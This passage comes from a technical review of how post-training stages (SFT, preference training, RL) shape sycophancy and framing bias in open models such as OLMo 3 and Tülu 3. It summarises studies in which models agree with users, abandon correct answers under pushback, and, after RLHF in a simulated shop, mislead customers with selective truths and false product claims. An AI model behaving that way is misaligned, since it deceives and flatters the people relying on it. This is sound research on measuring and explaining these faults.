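Cho and Koshiyama emphasize the direction of change. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs, which suggests that something in each family's post-training pushes skew consistently in one direction. For frame sensitivity, the size of the change matters more than its direction. Sensitivity grew in six pairs and shrank in five. Post-training almost removed a 16-point effect from Qwen3 14B and created one nearly as large in Qwen3 4B. These results show no general tendency for post-training to make models more or less sensitive to wording.

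Three of the pairs are weak evidence. The prompt required a reply in a fixed data format, and the two Llama 3.1 base models produced a usable one only 58% to 63% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11% of the time. The chat versions had also been through every stage of post-training, so even a reliable difference would not show whether SFT or a later stage caused it. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the reward used for Llama may have favoured confident, helpful answers, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

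In their control condition, where the scenario stated the probability, the finished models repeated it with zero skew. A model that reads either version of an equivalent pair, such as "60% survive" and "40% die", can therefore probably work out that the odds are the same. If its advice still changes, as it did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the wording probably affects how the model uses the figure, not its ability to read it.

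For the same reason, probability estimates are a poor substitute for advice. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it would recommend acting and, separately, not acting. GPT-5.4's skew was +10.0 for probabilities but −37.4 for recommendations. The negative skew means that it gave low ratings to both acting and not acting. A checkpoint could become more even-handed in one task and less so in the other.

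#### Lenient judgements

A different kind of optimism also seems to exist before post-training. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge whether 1,099 research proposals were methodologically sound. The proposals came from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and the labels came from the reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve finished models approved an average of 74% of the proposals that reviewers had scored low. The paper compared base and instruction-tuned versions of only one model, Qwen3.5-35B, and found them similarly lenient under the ordinary prompt. Ho and colleagues consider this consistent with the leniency originating earlier in training, though a base model's training may already include assistant-style text, as OLMo 3's does.

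That comparison covers one model, and approving a bad proposal may only mean that the model missed the flaw. GPT-5.4 detected glaring faults more reliably than subtle ones. It approved 77 of 100 sound proposals, but only one after the researchers replaced the datasets and metrics with some from an unrelated field. The benchmark also doesn't include equivalent wordings. False approvals fell from 74.0% to 19.9% when a stricter prompt told the models to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, but the two prompts set different standards.

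### Sycophancy in three lineages

The most complete stage-by-stage evidence comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, who set out to test the common claim that preference training causes sycophancy. They compared the base, SFT, preference and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B on three benchmarks:

- *SycEval* asks questions in mathematics and medicine, then disputes the model's answer. The score is the share of challenges that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
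- The *Perez* test presents a user who states an opinion and asks for the model's view. The score is the share of clear answers that agree with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- *ELEPHANT* mostly uses requests for personal advice. A judge model, GPT-4o, decides whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise.

| Benchmark | Lineage | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
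|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

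In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference checkpoint's. The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely established by the end of SFT. The high scores they report for base models also fit the finding by Yao and colleagues that deference to claims in the prompt appears before post-training.

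The evidence rules out the simple explanation that a neutral SFT model becomes sycophantic through preference training. But the lineages differ in a way the averages don't show. Three of the four increases occurred in OLMo 3, whose scores rose on every benchmark, though by no more than 4 points.

The 92% figure also understates how much the preference stage sometimes mattered, because it includes behaviour already present in the base model. On the Perez test, Tülu 3's score rose by 12.7 points between the base and SFT checkpoints and by another 7.2 during DPO. The SFT score was 92% of the DPO score, but DPO accounted for more than a third of the total rise. A framing study should report changes in points instead of such ratios.

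Missing checkpoints can be just as misleading. SmolLM3's sycophancy rate on SycEval was 65.9% in the base model, 24.5% in a checkpoint Hugging Face released from after extra training on reasoning, and 53.4% after SFT. SFT more than doubled the rate, but comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would suggest that it made the model less sycophantic. For OLMo 3, Yang and colleagues tested the base model and Instruct SFT but not Think SFT, which comes between them, so their results don't show which SFT stage caused the change.

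#### Accepting the premise

One part of ELEPHANT is called "framing". It measures whether a reply accepts the assumptions in the user's question or challenges them, which again is not a response to equivalent wordings. It is still worth separating from the total, because it behaved quite differently from the rest. These are the percentages of replies to open-ended advice questions that accepted the premise:

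| Lineage | Base, all replies | Base, coherent replies | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.8 | 93.9 | 90.1 | 81.6 | 82.1 |
| Tülu 3 | 84.3 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| SmolLM3 | 79.9 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 95.2 |

The last three columns also count only coherent replies. In these replies, the base models already accepted the premise more than 90% of the time, compared with 63% for the human answers supplied with the benchmark. SFT then changed the rate by less than 4 percentage points in each lineage.

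The first two columns show that the measured effect of SFT depends on whether incoherent base-model replies are filtered out. In OLMo 3, SFT increased premise acceptance by about 4 points if all the base model's replies count, but reduced it by about 4 points if only the coherent ones do. Yang and colleagues kept only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies, depending on the lineage and the set of questions, and those replies may come from the easier questions. The base models also answered a plain question-and-answer prompt, while later checkpoints used their chat templates. The difference between base and SFT checkpoints may therefore reflect the change of prompt and the heavy selection of replies as well as training. The comparison between SFT and preference training is much cleaner, since both checkpoints used chat templates and nearly all their replies to the advice questions passed the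 filter.

Emotional validation changed far more than premise acceptance. Between the base and SFT checkpoints, the share of coherent advice that validated the user's feelings rose from 47% to 84% in OLMo 3, from 44% to 65% in Tülu 3 and from 37% to 81% in SmolLM3. The filter alone is unlikely to explain increases this large. A model could plausibly learn a warmer way of talking during SFT, and a preference for favourable wording might come with it. But a sympathetic reply can still use an unfavourable frame such as "40% die", so only measuring the favourable-frame rate could confirm the connection.

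Warmth and premise acceptance can move in opposite directions, which a single sycophancy score would obscure. ELEPHANT includes Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, chosen because the community had decided that they did. During OLMo 3's preference stage, validation of these posters rose from 74% to 88%, while acceptance of their premises fell from 88% to 70%.

The ELEPHANT total in the larger table averages four of the seven available sub-scores, leaving out premise acceptance on both the advice questions and the Reddit posts. With all seven included, OLMo 3's increase during preference training shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.2, while Tülu 3's decrease of 0.8 becomes an increase of 1.5. The preference stage would then have raised sycophancy in five of the nine comparisons instead of four. Both counts support the view that the stage's effects were mixed and mostly small,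 but neither count should carry much weight.

Base models can also appear biased or unbiased simply because they repeat one answer. When asked for a one-word verdict on the same Reddit posts, the OLMo 3 base model sided with the poster in 99.7% of cases and the SmolLM3 base model in 0.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for one label over the other. A base model that always answers "yes" in a framing test would appear unaffected by wording even if the wording shifted its log-odds.

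### What the SFT data could have taught

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. For 450 questions from the Perez test, they recorded a model's internal activations when it gave the sycophantic answer and when it gave the other answer. The average difference between the two defines a direction, and they measured how far each training example moved the activations along that direction. They cite earlier work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, which found that similar directions for personality traits mostly form before SFT, by the early part of mid-training.

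On average, SFT and preference data scored similarly in SmolLM3, preference data scored higher in OLMo 3, and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. However, the SFT stages used about 43 times as many examples as the preference stages in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in every lineage also came from SFT. Yang and colleagues infer that the models had the most exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

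Exposure is a reasonable measure for SFT but less suitable for preference training, which depends on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. In all three lineages, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so the preference data favoured the sycophantic direction. We can't tell from a count of examples how strong that influence was compared with SFT's.

There is also some doubt about what the direction represents. The researchers tested it by adding it to the models' activations while the models answered 20 leading questions, such as a request to confirm that blood is blue inside the body. A judge's sycophancy rating, out of 100, rose by 26.5 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 (standard error 3.4) in OLMo 3. Strong steering also made models say "Agree" when the sycophantic answer was to disagree, so the direction may partly represent agreement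 in general.

Many of the highest-scoring datasets involved invented personas, and their text tended to be subjective and to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". The lowest-scoring text was drier and more factual. SFT on cheerful answers may also teach a model to prefer "90% survive" to "10% die", or the direction may only detect cheerfulness. Extending the proposed search of the preference pairs to the SFT answers would be more informative than guessing.

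Such a search would not show where the teacher models got their habits. GPT-4.1 wrote many of the answers used in OLMo 3's Instruct SFT, and models of that kind have normally had their own preference training. If human raters once rewarded GPT-4.1 for favourable wording, OLMo 3 could inherit the habit before its own preference stage began. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. As a preliminary check, they scored a set of human preference data and found that it activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data did. But the teachers were not trained on that dataset, so their preference training could still be the original cause of a behaviour that first appears in a lineage at SFT.

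## What happens at the preference stage

Preference training teaches a model to exaggerate the difference between two sets of answers, rather than to copy examples as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A slight lean in the data towards wording such as "90% survive" can therefore matter much more at this stage than during SFT. How much more depends on the settings, how long training lasts, and whether the data lean that way at all.

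### Copying and amplifying

Suppose that the favourable wording of a fact earns an extra reward $d$ over the unfavourable wording, and that the answers are otherwise equally good. Let $f$ be the favourable share of a model's one-sided statements before the preference stage, and $f^*$ the share at the exact optimum of the reward objective. In terms of odds, the log-odds formula given earlier becomes

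$$\frac{f^*}{1-f^*} = e^{d/\beta}\,\frac{f}{1-f}$$

In the earlier example ($d = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$), the odds of a favourable frame grew by a factor of about 7.4, which raised the rate from 50% to 88%. The same factor would raise a rate of 10% to 45%, and a rate of 90% to 98.5%. The result is very sensitive to $\beta$. With the same $d$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a rate of 50% would rise only to 60%.

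SFT moves the model towards the share of favourable wording in its examples instead of multiplying the odds. If that share is $s$, the part of the loss that depends on the choice of wording is $-s\log f-(1-s)\log(1-f)$, which is smallest at $f = s$ wherever the model started. So if 55% of the examples use "90% survive", a model that starts at 90% would fall to 55% at the SFT optimum, but it would rise to 98.5% under preference training if raters preferred the favourable wording in 55% of comparisons. Once SFT has reached its optimum, repeating it on the same examples has no further effect. A second preference stage takes the result of the first as its reference model and multiplies the odds again, raising the probability from 88% to 98%.

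Real preference training usually falls short of the optimum because the push towards it is weak. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the favourable wording so far, and $w$ the probability that raters choose that wording. Raising $\Delta$ slightly reduces the average DPO loss at the rate

$$\beta\,\big[w-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

At the start, this is 0.005 for $w = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.1$. For a difference on which raters always agree ($w = 1$), it is 0.05, ten times as much. Early training therefore mostly teaches the model clear differences in quality. The push on wording also weakens as $\Delta$ approaches its target of 2. A favourable-frame rate that starts at 50% rises to 73% if training stops halfway to the target, and to 62% if it stops a quarter of the way. A smaller $\beta$ moves the target further away but also weakens the push, so a short run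 with a small $\beta$ does not necessarily produce a larger shift.

Training can also overshoot the target of 2, which exists only because the favourable wording loses 45% of the comparisons. But most prompts in a preference dataset have only one pair with one label, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens. A model that memorizes individual pairs could therefore go well past the target on those prompts.

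Ai2's recipes use a length-normalized version of DPO, which divides each answer's change in log-probability by its number of tokens:

$$\ell_{\text{norm}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{h_\theta(x,y_c)}{|y_c|}-\frac{h_\theta(x,y_r)}{|y_r|}\right]\right)$$

If both answers have $n$ tokens, this is ordinary DPO with $\beta/n$ in place of $\beta$, so a coefficient that looks large may in effect be small. With $\beta = 5$, a pair of 20-token summaries has an effective coefficient of 0.25, and the optimum for $d = 0.2$ raises a rate from 50% to 69%. For 100-token answers, the effective coefficient is 0.05 and the optimum is 98%. At 500 tokens, the optimum would shift the log-odds by 20, which no real run would approach, because the push is inversely proportional to length. To estimate how much a length-normalized stage could change a model's wording, a researcher needs the answer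 lengths as well as the published $\beta$.

### Do ratings depend on wording?

If the choice between equivalent wordings doesn't affect raters' judgments, $d$ is zero and the multiplier is 1. Psychology research on framing suggests that it does affect them, but there is little direct evidence from the ratings used to train models.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these ratings do not reflect genuine preferences. They reanalysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a request to an AI system is, from 0 to 100. In three pairs of requests, both requests had the same meaning in different words and were rated by the same people, which gave 281 comparisons. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's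 boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

Those two requests are close in meaning but not strictly equivalent, and three pairs are too few for a general estimate. The 16.7% also includes ordinary inconsistency, which can't be separated out because nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rough measure of this inconsistency in another dataset, PRISM, where people scored AI answers. When the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. For the equivalent requests in PluriHarms, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. The tasks are different, but the comparison suggests that much of the inconsistency would remain if the wording barely changed.

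A reward difference also requires raters to favour the same wording. If half of them score the first wording higher and half the second, $d$ averages out to zero however large the individual differences are. PluriHarms can't show whether raters agree on framing, because they judged requests rather than answers and neither item in a pair was the "good news" version.

Reward models offer a more direct view, because anyone can enter an answer and read its score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examines how ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" As expected, more positive words scored higher. In nine of the ten models, the scores also differed more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. For the worst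 thing ever, the scores differed more sharply among negative words in five of the ten models.

The "best" and "worst" questions call for different answers, so comparing them doesn't test equivalent wordings, but it does show that the reward for a positive or negative word depends on the tone of the question. The extra reward for "90% survive" may therefore be larger when a user asks about an operation's benefits than about its risks. Christian and colleagues also found that common words tended to score higher, in seven to ten of the models depending on the question, so a wording could earn extra reward just because it is the usual way to state the fact. Reward models from the same developer differed considerably in which words they scored as best, so $d$ may vary from one reward model to the next. A researcher could easily measure $d$ by scoring both one-sentence summaries of the same hospital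 record and subtracting one score from the other.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to that test. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature, such as flattery or vagueness, became stronger while the rest stayed much the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Several reward models and three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs. People chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, while the commercial models chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

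The people's choices correspond to a $d$ of about zero and the judges' to between 1.1 and 1.7, at least five times the value in the 88% example. GPT-4o also judged the preference pairs for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, so a preference for favourable wording could come from a model judge even if human raters had none. But with only 100 pairs, the 50% observed for people is also compatible with a true rate of 55%. Distinguishing the two reliably would take about 780 pairs, so a study of this size could easily miss the slight preference in the worked example.

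One of their results suggests that preferences this small matter. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, it was the chosen answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models trained on that dataset favoured jargon much more often than people did. The base models may have contributed to this, but a strong preference can apparently develop even when the data favours jargon only slightly.

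### When unwelcome facts go missing

No study has measured the favourable-frame rate before and after preference training. The nearest evidence is on "paltering", the use of literally true statements to mislead, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risks. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured it in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

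The main test was a simulated shop called Marketplace. The assistant can see some or all of each product's features, while the customer sees only the price and has to ask about the rest. After RLHF, paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points, and the share of answers given the highest satisfaction rating rose by 48 points to over 80%. Paltering also rose by 7.9 points on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 different assistant roles, and by 4.1 points on questions about politics.

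RLHF also made the model more likely to make false claims. When the product lacked the feature that the customer wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. These results don't show that preference training favours good news when every available answer is accurate, because a model that learns to say whatever pleases the customer will palter too. In a regression of how well customers' purchases served them, paltering was associated with the largest loss after RLHF. That loss grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss associated with unsupported claims stayed at a little over 0.5.

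The reward in this experiment also favours deception unusually strongly, because customers rate the conversation and a false assurance is pleasant to hear. The much smaller increases outside the shop suggest that the deception only partly carried over to other settings. Those smaller figures are also somewhat uncertain because of the labelling. OpenAI's o3-mini identified the paltering. It matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases, but the people hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's $\alpha$ was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Labelling errors could not plausibly produce a rise of 58 points, but they could account for much of a 4-point rise.

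The preference stage made OLMo 2 7B much less likely to show a related fault, offering sympathy and little else. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tested whether advice is still useful once the comforting sentences are removed, and counted an answer as a failure if it offered little besides sympathy. In their example, a frightened user who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. In 65 of their scenarios, the user is distressed and also faces a hard fact that rules out the obvious plan, such as a missed eligibility deadline. The base model and the SFT checkpoint each failed 34 of these (52.3%), while the DPO checkpoint failed 9 (13.8%).

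GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 scored these answers, and such judges are least reliable on this question. On a sample of answers from other models, their average severity scores for the fault agreed only moderately with two independent people's scores (a weighted $\kappa$ of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, a drop of 25 scenarios out of 65 is large. The equal rates before and after SFT are harder to interpret, because a base model can fail by rambling and a fine-tuned one by being sympathetic and vague. Longer answers may also have helped the DPO model, since they have more room for practical advice. Across the 18 finished models in the study, those with longer answers failed less often, although Ariel and Laban conclude from a further analysis within the responses that length does not explain their results.

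An answer that comforts the user but omits the deadline leaves out an unwelcome fact, much like the salesman's answer in Marketplace. Preference training made such omissions more common in Marketplace and less common in OLMo 2. This would be expected if the stage amplifies whatever distinguishes the better-rated answers. Satisfied customers in Marketplace rewarded good news, whereas GPT-4o, which ranked the answers for OLMo 2, probably rewarded complete and practical ones. Knowing that a model went through DPO is therefore not enough to predict whether it will favour good news.

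### Habits that come from the pair of teachers

The delta-learning pairs in OLMo 3 have no rater, so any habit the model learns from them must come from the contrast between Qwen3-32B's and Qwen3-0.6B's responses. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this for sycophancy in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They gave OLMo 3 7B Instruct 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, then challenged its correct answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate hardly changed during RL.

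They then ran DPO again from the same SFT checkpoint with different parts of the data:

| Training after SFT | Answers given up when challenged |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Full DPO data | 32% |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 35% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | Less than half of the full rise |
| Delta-learning pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | Less than half of the full rise |

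The row for reversed labels is the most informative. Its prompts and answers are the same as in the row for delta-learning pairs, and only the preference between the answers is reversed, so neither the subject matter nor simply training on Qwen's answers can explain the rise. The original labels produced a rise of 23 points and the reversed labels a fall of 11, but in log-odds the fall was more than twice as large as the rise (3.1 against 1.4).

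Qwen3-32B gives up correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training the student on the contrast between their answers moved it further than SFT on the chosen answers, which only imitates the larger model. This fits the idea that SFT copies a behaviour while preference training amplifies it. Six other methods that learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, including some that use no reference model, raised the rate at which the student gives up correct answers at least as much as DPO did, so the effect doesn't depend on the details of the DPO loss.

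The change was also far smaller than the exact optimum would imply. If the objective could act on this habit directly, based only on the ratio of 22.5, even $\beta = 1$ would raise the rate from 12% to about 75%, and smaller values would raise it close to 100%. One reason for the shortfall is that the training data almost never contain the situation in the test. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those 11, the chosen and rejected answers both comply with the user's request, and neither accepts a false claim.

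The data do not favour agreement more generally either. When Blank and colleagues had a model score every pair, 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view in the prompt. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy did not reduce it, although the method used to identify them had worked for another fault. The signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

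This weakens the case for predicting frame drift by counting phrases. If Qwen3-32B favours good news more than Qwen3-0.6B does, the student might learn to do the same from preference pairs that never mention a survival rate. Researchers who searched those pairs would find no difference between $p$ and $q$ and wrongly predict no change. It would be better to test the two teachers directly, by giving both Qwen models the hospital records and the equivalent pairs and checking whether the larger one has the higher favourable-frame rate or the greater frame sensitivity.

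A study of sycophancy gives that approach some support. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers, with both teachers in each pair from the same model family. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But larger models in these families tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so a large ratio usually also means a large gap in ability. The students may have become more sycophantic because they learned to resemble a larger model in general, not because they picked up that specific habit. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, although the prediction for OLMo 3 is the same under both.

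The choice of teachers mattered a lot for Tülu 3 8B. Its official DPO stage, which used GPT-judged pairs, slightly lowered the rate at which it gave up correct answers, as Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also found. When Blank and colleagues kept the SFT checkpoint and the prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, the rate more than doubled. GPT-4o was one of the models that preferred flattering answers in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, yet training on its choices did not make Tülu 3 more likely to give up correct answers. A judge's preferences among single answers may therefore be a poor guide to how the student will behave in a conversation.

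### Why two studies of OLMo 3 7B blame different stages

Blank and colleagues conclude that sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B emerges at DPO, while Yang and colleagues attribute most of it to SFT. Part of the disagreement is about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Of the three benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, only SycEval challenges correct answers, and the sycophancy rate on it rose only slightly during DPO. The other two measure behaviours that were already common after SFT.

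The two tests start from such different levels because they use different kinds of questions. Blank and colleagues kept only questions that every model in their study answered correctly, including Qwen3-0.6B. A 7B model should answer these with high confidence, so it abandons few of its correct answers when challenged after SFT. SycEval has no such filter, and the model probably answers many of its questions correctly with low confidence. The form of the challenge matters too. When Blank and colleagues added challenges that named a particular wrong answer, every model abandoned correct answers more often.

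Different starting levels do not explain the different changes, though. The rise from 12% to 32% is a shift of 1.2 in log-odds. The same shift would have raised the SycEval rate from 60.5% to about 84%, far above the 63.8% that Yang and colleagues observed. DPO may have weakened mainly the model's firmest answers, or the model may have given in more easily because Blank and colleagues required short replies with no explanation. Running both sets of questions with the same challenges and reply format would distinguish between these explanations.

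A third study, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), finds a different pattern in the same model. Parikh asked models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat, and accepted only yes or no. The neutral question is "Is Luna the better choice?" Another version states a preference first ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), and two more use a statement with a tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?" or "maybe?"). Each version is run once for each option, so a model's bias toward one option cancels out. The table gives the differences in the rate of "yes", in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

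| Lineage | Comparison | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Stated preference, against neutral | −1 (−8 to 5) | 13 (6 to 21) | 18 (10 to 26) | 18 (8 to 27) |
| | "Right?", against neutral | −1 (−9 to 7) | −3 (−11 to 5) | 3 (−4 to 11) | 9 (1 to 18) |
| | "Maybe?", against "right?" | 5 (−2 to 12) | 10 (3 to 17) | 7 (0 to 14) | 10 (2 to 19) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Stated preference, against neutral | 19 (11 to 26) | 19 (10 to 28) | 42 (28 to 56) | 36 (23 to 49) |
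| | "Right?", against neutral | 9 (2 to 16) | 8 (2 to 14) | 16 (9 to 22) | 16 (10 to 22) |
| | "Maybe?", against "right?" | −3 (−11 to 5) | 7 (2 to 12) | 18 (10 to 26) | 13 (5 to 22) |
| Tülu 3 8B | Stated preference, against neutral | 2 (−6 to 10) | 20 (15 to 26) | 24 (16 to 32) | 24 (17 to 31) |
| | "Right?", against neutral | 3 (−4 to 9) | 12 (6 to 19) | 2 (−6 to 11) | 4 (−4 to 13) |
| | "Maybe?", against "right?" | −4 (−11 to 2) | 13 (7 to 19) | 30 (22 to 38) | 22 (15 to 30) |

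In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of a stated preference appears at SFT and grows only slightly at DPO, which is closer to the account by Yang and colleagues. The effect of "right?" is distinguishable from zero only after RL. This doesn't establish that RL caused it, because the effect is only 6 points larger than at the DPO checkpoint and the intervals overlap heavily. In the 32B model, the effect of a stated preference is already present at the base checkpoint and more than doubles at DPO. A fourth pipeline, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, has only a base and a final checkpoint, and the effect of a stated preference rises from 17 to 31 points between them.

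For Tülu 3, two of the comparisons moved in opposite directions during DPO. The effect of "right?" fell from 12 points to 2, while the gap between "maybe?" and "right?" grew from 13 to 30. A study that used only one of these comparisons would conclude that preference training made the model either less sensitive to the user's phrasing or much more sensitive, depending on which it used.

These comparisons are closer to framing than most sycophancy tests, because the tag changes the wording without adding facts about the decision. But the tag also signals what the user hopes to hear, and "maybe?" can be read as asking only whether Luna might be better, which is easy to agree with. Parikh also found, in 106 finished models, most of them commercial, that rewording the neutral question so that models said "yes" to it 10 points more often made the effect of "right?" about 4 points more negative.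 A training stage that makes a model more likely to say "yes" in general could therefore appear to change its response to the tag.

A model's tendency to answer "yes" can also distort the results. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B in the finished models, the effect of "right?" in Nemotron 3.5 Lightning changed from +16 to −8. The tests of training stages used only "yes" and "no", so some of the positive values in the table may reflect this tendency. A framing study should run the same swap on every checkpoint.

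The open lineages may also be a poor guide to recent commercial models. In the same panel, 35 of the 106 models agreed significantly less when the user added "right?", and newer releases tended to resist it more. No stage of the four open pipelines showed this resistance. Parikh suggests that the newer models went through a training step that the open recipes lack. If so, a commercial model's preference stage could affect framing differently from OLMo 3's.

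## What reinforcement-learning checkpoints add

When reinforcement learning (RL) uses an answer key, it rewards a correct solution regardless of wording, so a rise in the favourable-frame rate during RL needs an explanation other than that reward. Related behaviours do change during RL. In OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that agreement with users' stated opinions rose by nearly 12 points, and Parikh could distinguish the effect of "right?" from zero only after RL.

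An answer key can still favour a wording indirectly, if the model happens to use that wording in answers that are more often correct. Let $\lambda$ be the log-odds of the favourable wording on a prompt, $f$ its share of the answers, and $\bar r_{\text{fav}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{unf}}$ the average rewards of answers with each wording. Then

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\lambda} = f(1-f)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{fav}} - \bar r_{\text{unf}}\big)$$

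This is zero if upbeat and dry answers are right equally often. But if upbeat answers were right 70% of the time and dry ones 60%, training would make the model more upbeat. Researchers can look for such a gap by sampling the DPO checkpoint's answers to the public RL prompts and scoring them.

### Possible causes of a rise

RL changes how long a model reasons. Ettinger and colleagues report that the outputs of OLMo 3 7B Think shortened slightly early in the RL run and then slowly lengthened. A change in framing caused by longer reasoning should follow a similar curve and disappear when the model answers with an empty reasoning trace.

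However, an empty trace can make the output worse. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used one on the OLMo 3 Think models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a judge model rated the news summaries much worse. One-sentence summaries of a hospital record could suffer too, so a study should check that their figures are right before it counts favourable wording. It can also leave the reasoning on and compare long and short traces that one checkpoint produced for the same prompt.

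The second candidate is a sharper output distribution. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. On average over 15 tasks, RL raised this diversity in the Think branch by 4% of the base model's level and lowered it in the Instruct branch by 5%. These changes are small, but phrasing matters more for framing, and it became more uniform on nearly all tasks.

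To separate sharpening from a general shift towards good news, a researcher can take each hospital record $i$, compute the log-odds $\lambda_i$ of a fixed favourable summary against its unfavourable counterpart, and fit

$$\lambda_i^{\text{after}} = a + k\,\lambda_i^{\text{before}}$$

Sharpening alone gives $k > 1$ and $a = 0$, while a general shift gives $a > 0$. With $a = 0.4$, a record that started at 50% would move to 60%. The records should include the mirrored versions.

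RL may also undo earlier training. The AlpacaEval score of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct rose from 42.2 to 69.7 during DPO and then fell to 59.8 during RL, losing more than a third of the gain. The 7B Think model lost nothing on the same benchmark, so this reversal doesn't happen in every model. It could explain a rise in favourable framing during RL only if an earlier stage had lowered it. In that case, the rate of favourable framing should return towards its old value without passing it, and other habits from that stage should weaken too.

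The model judge is the most direct possible cause of a rise in favourable framing during RL. It scored about 20% of the prompts in the Think RL data, a smaller share than in the Instruct data. Ettinger and colleagues found that RL on instruction following alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, whereas the full mix kept AlpacaEval scores high, which they attribute to the judge. The full mix also added mathematics and code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge, but it makes an influence on style plausible. In Mellum 2, by contrast, RL directly follows SFT and a program checks every answer, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), so a rise in favourable framing between those two checkpoints could not come from a judge.

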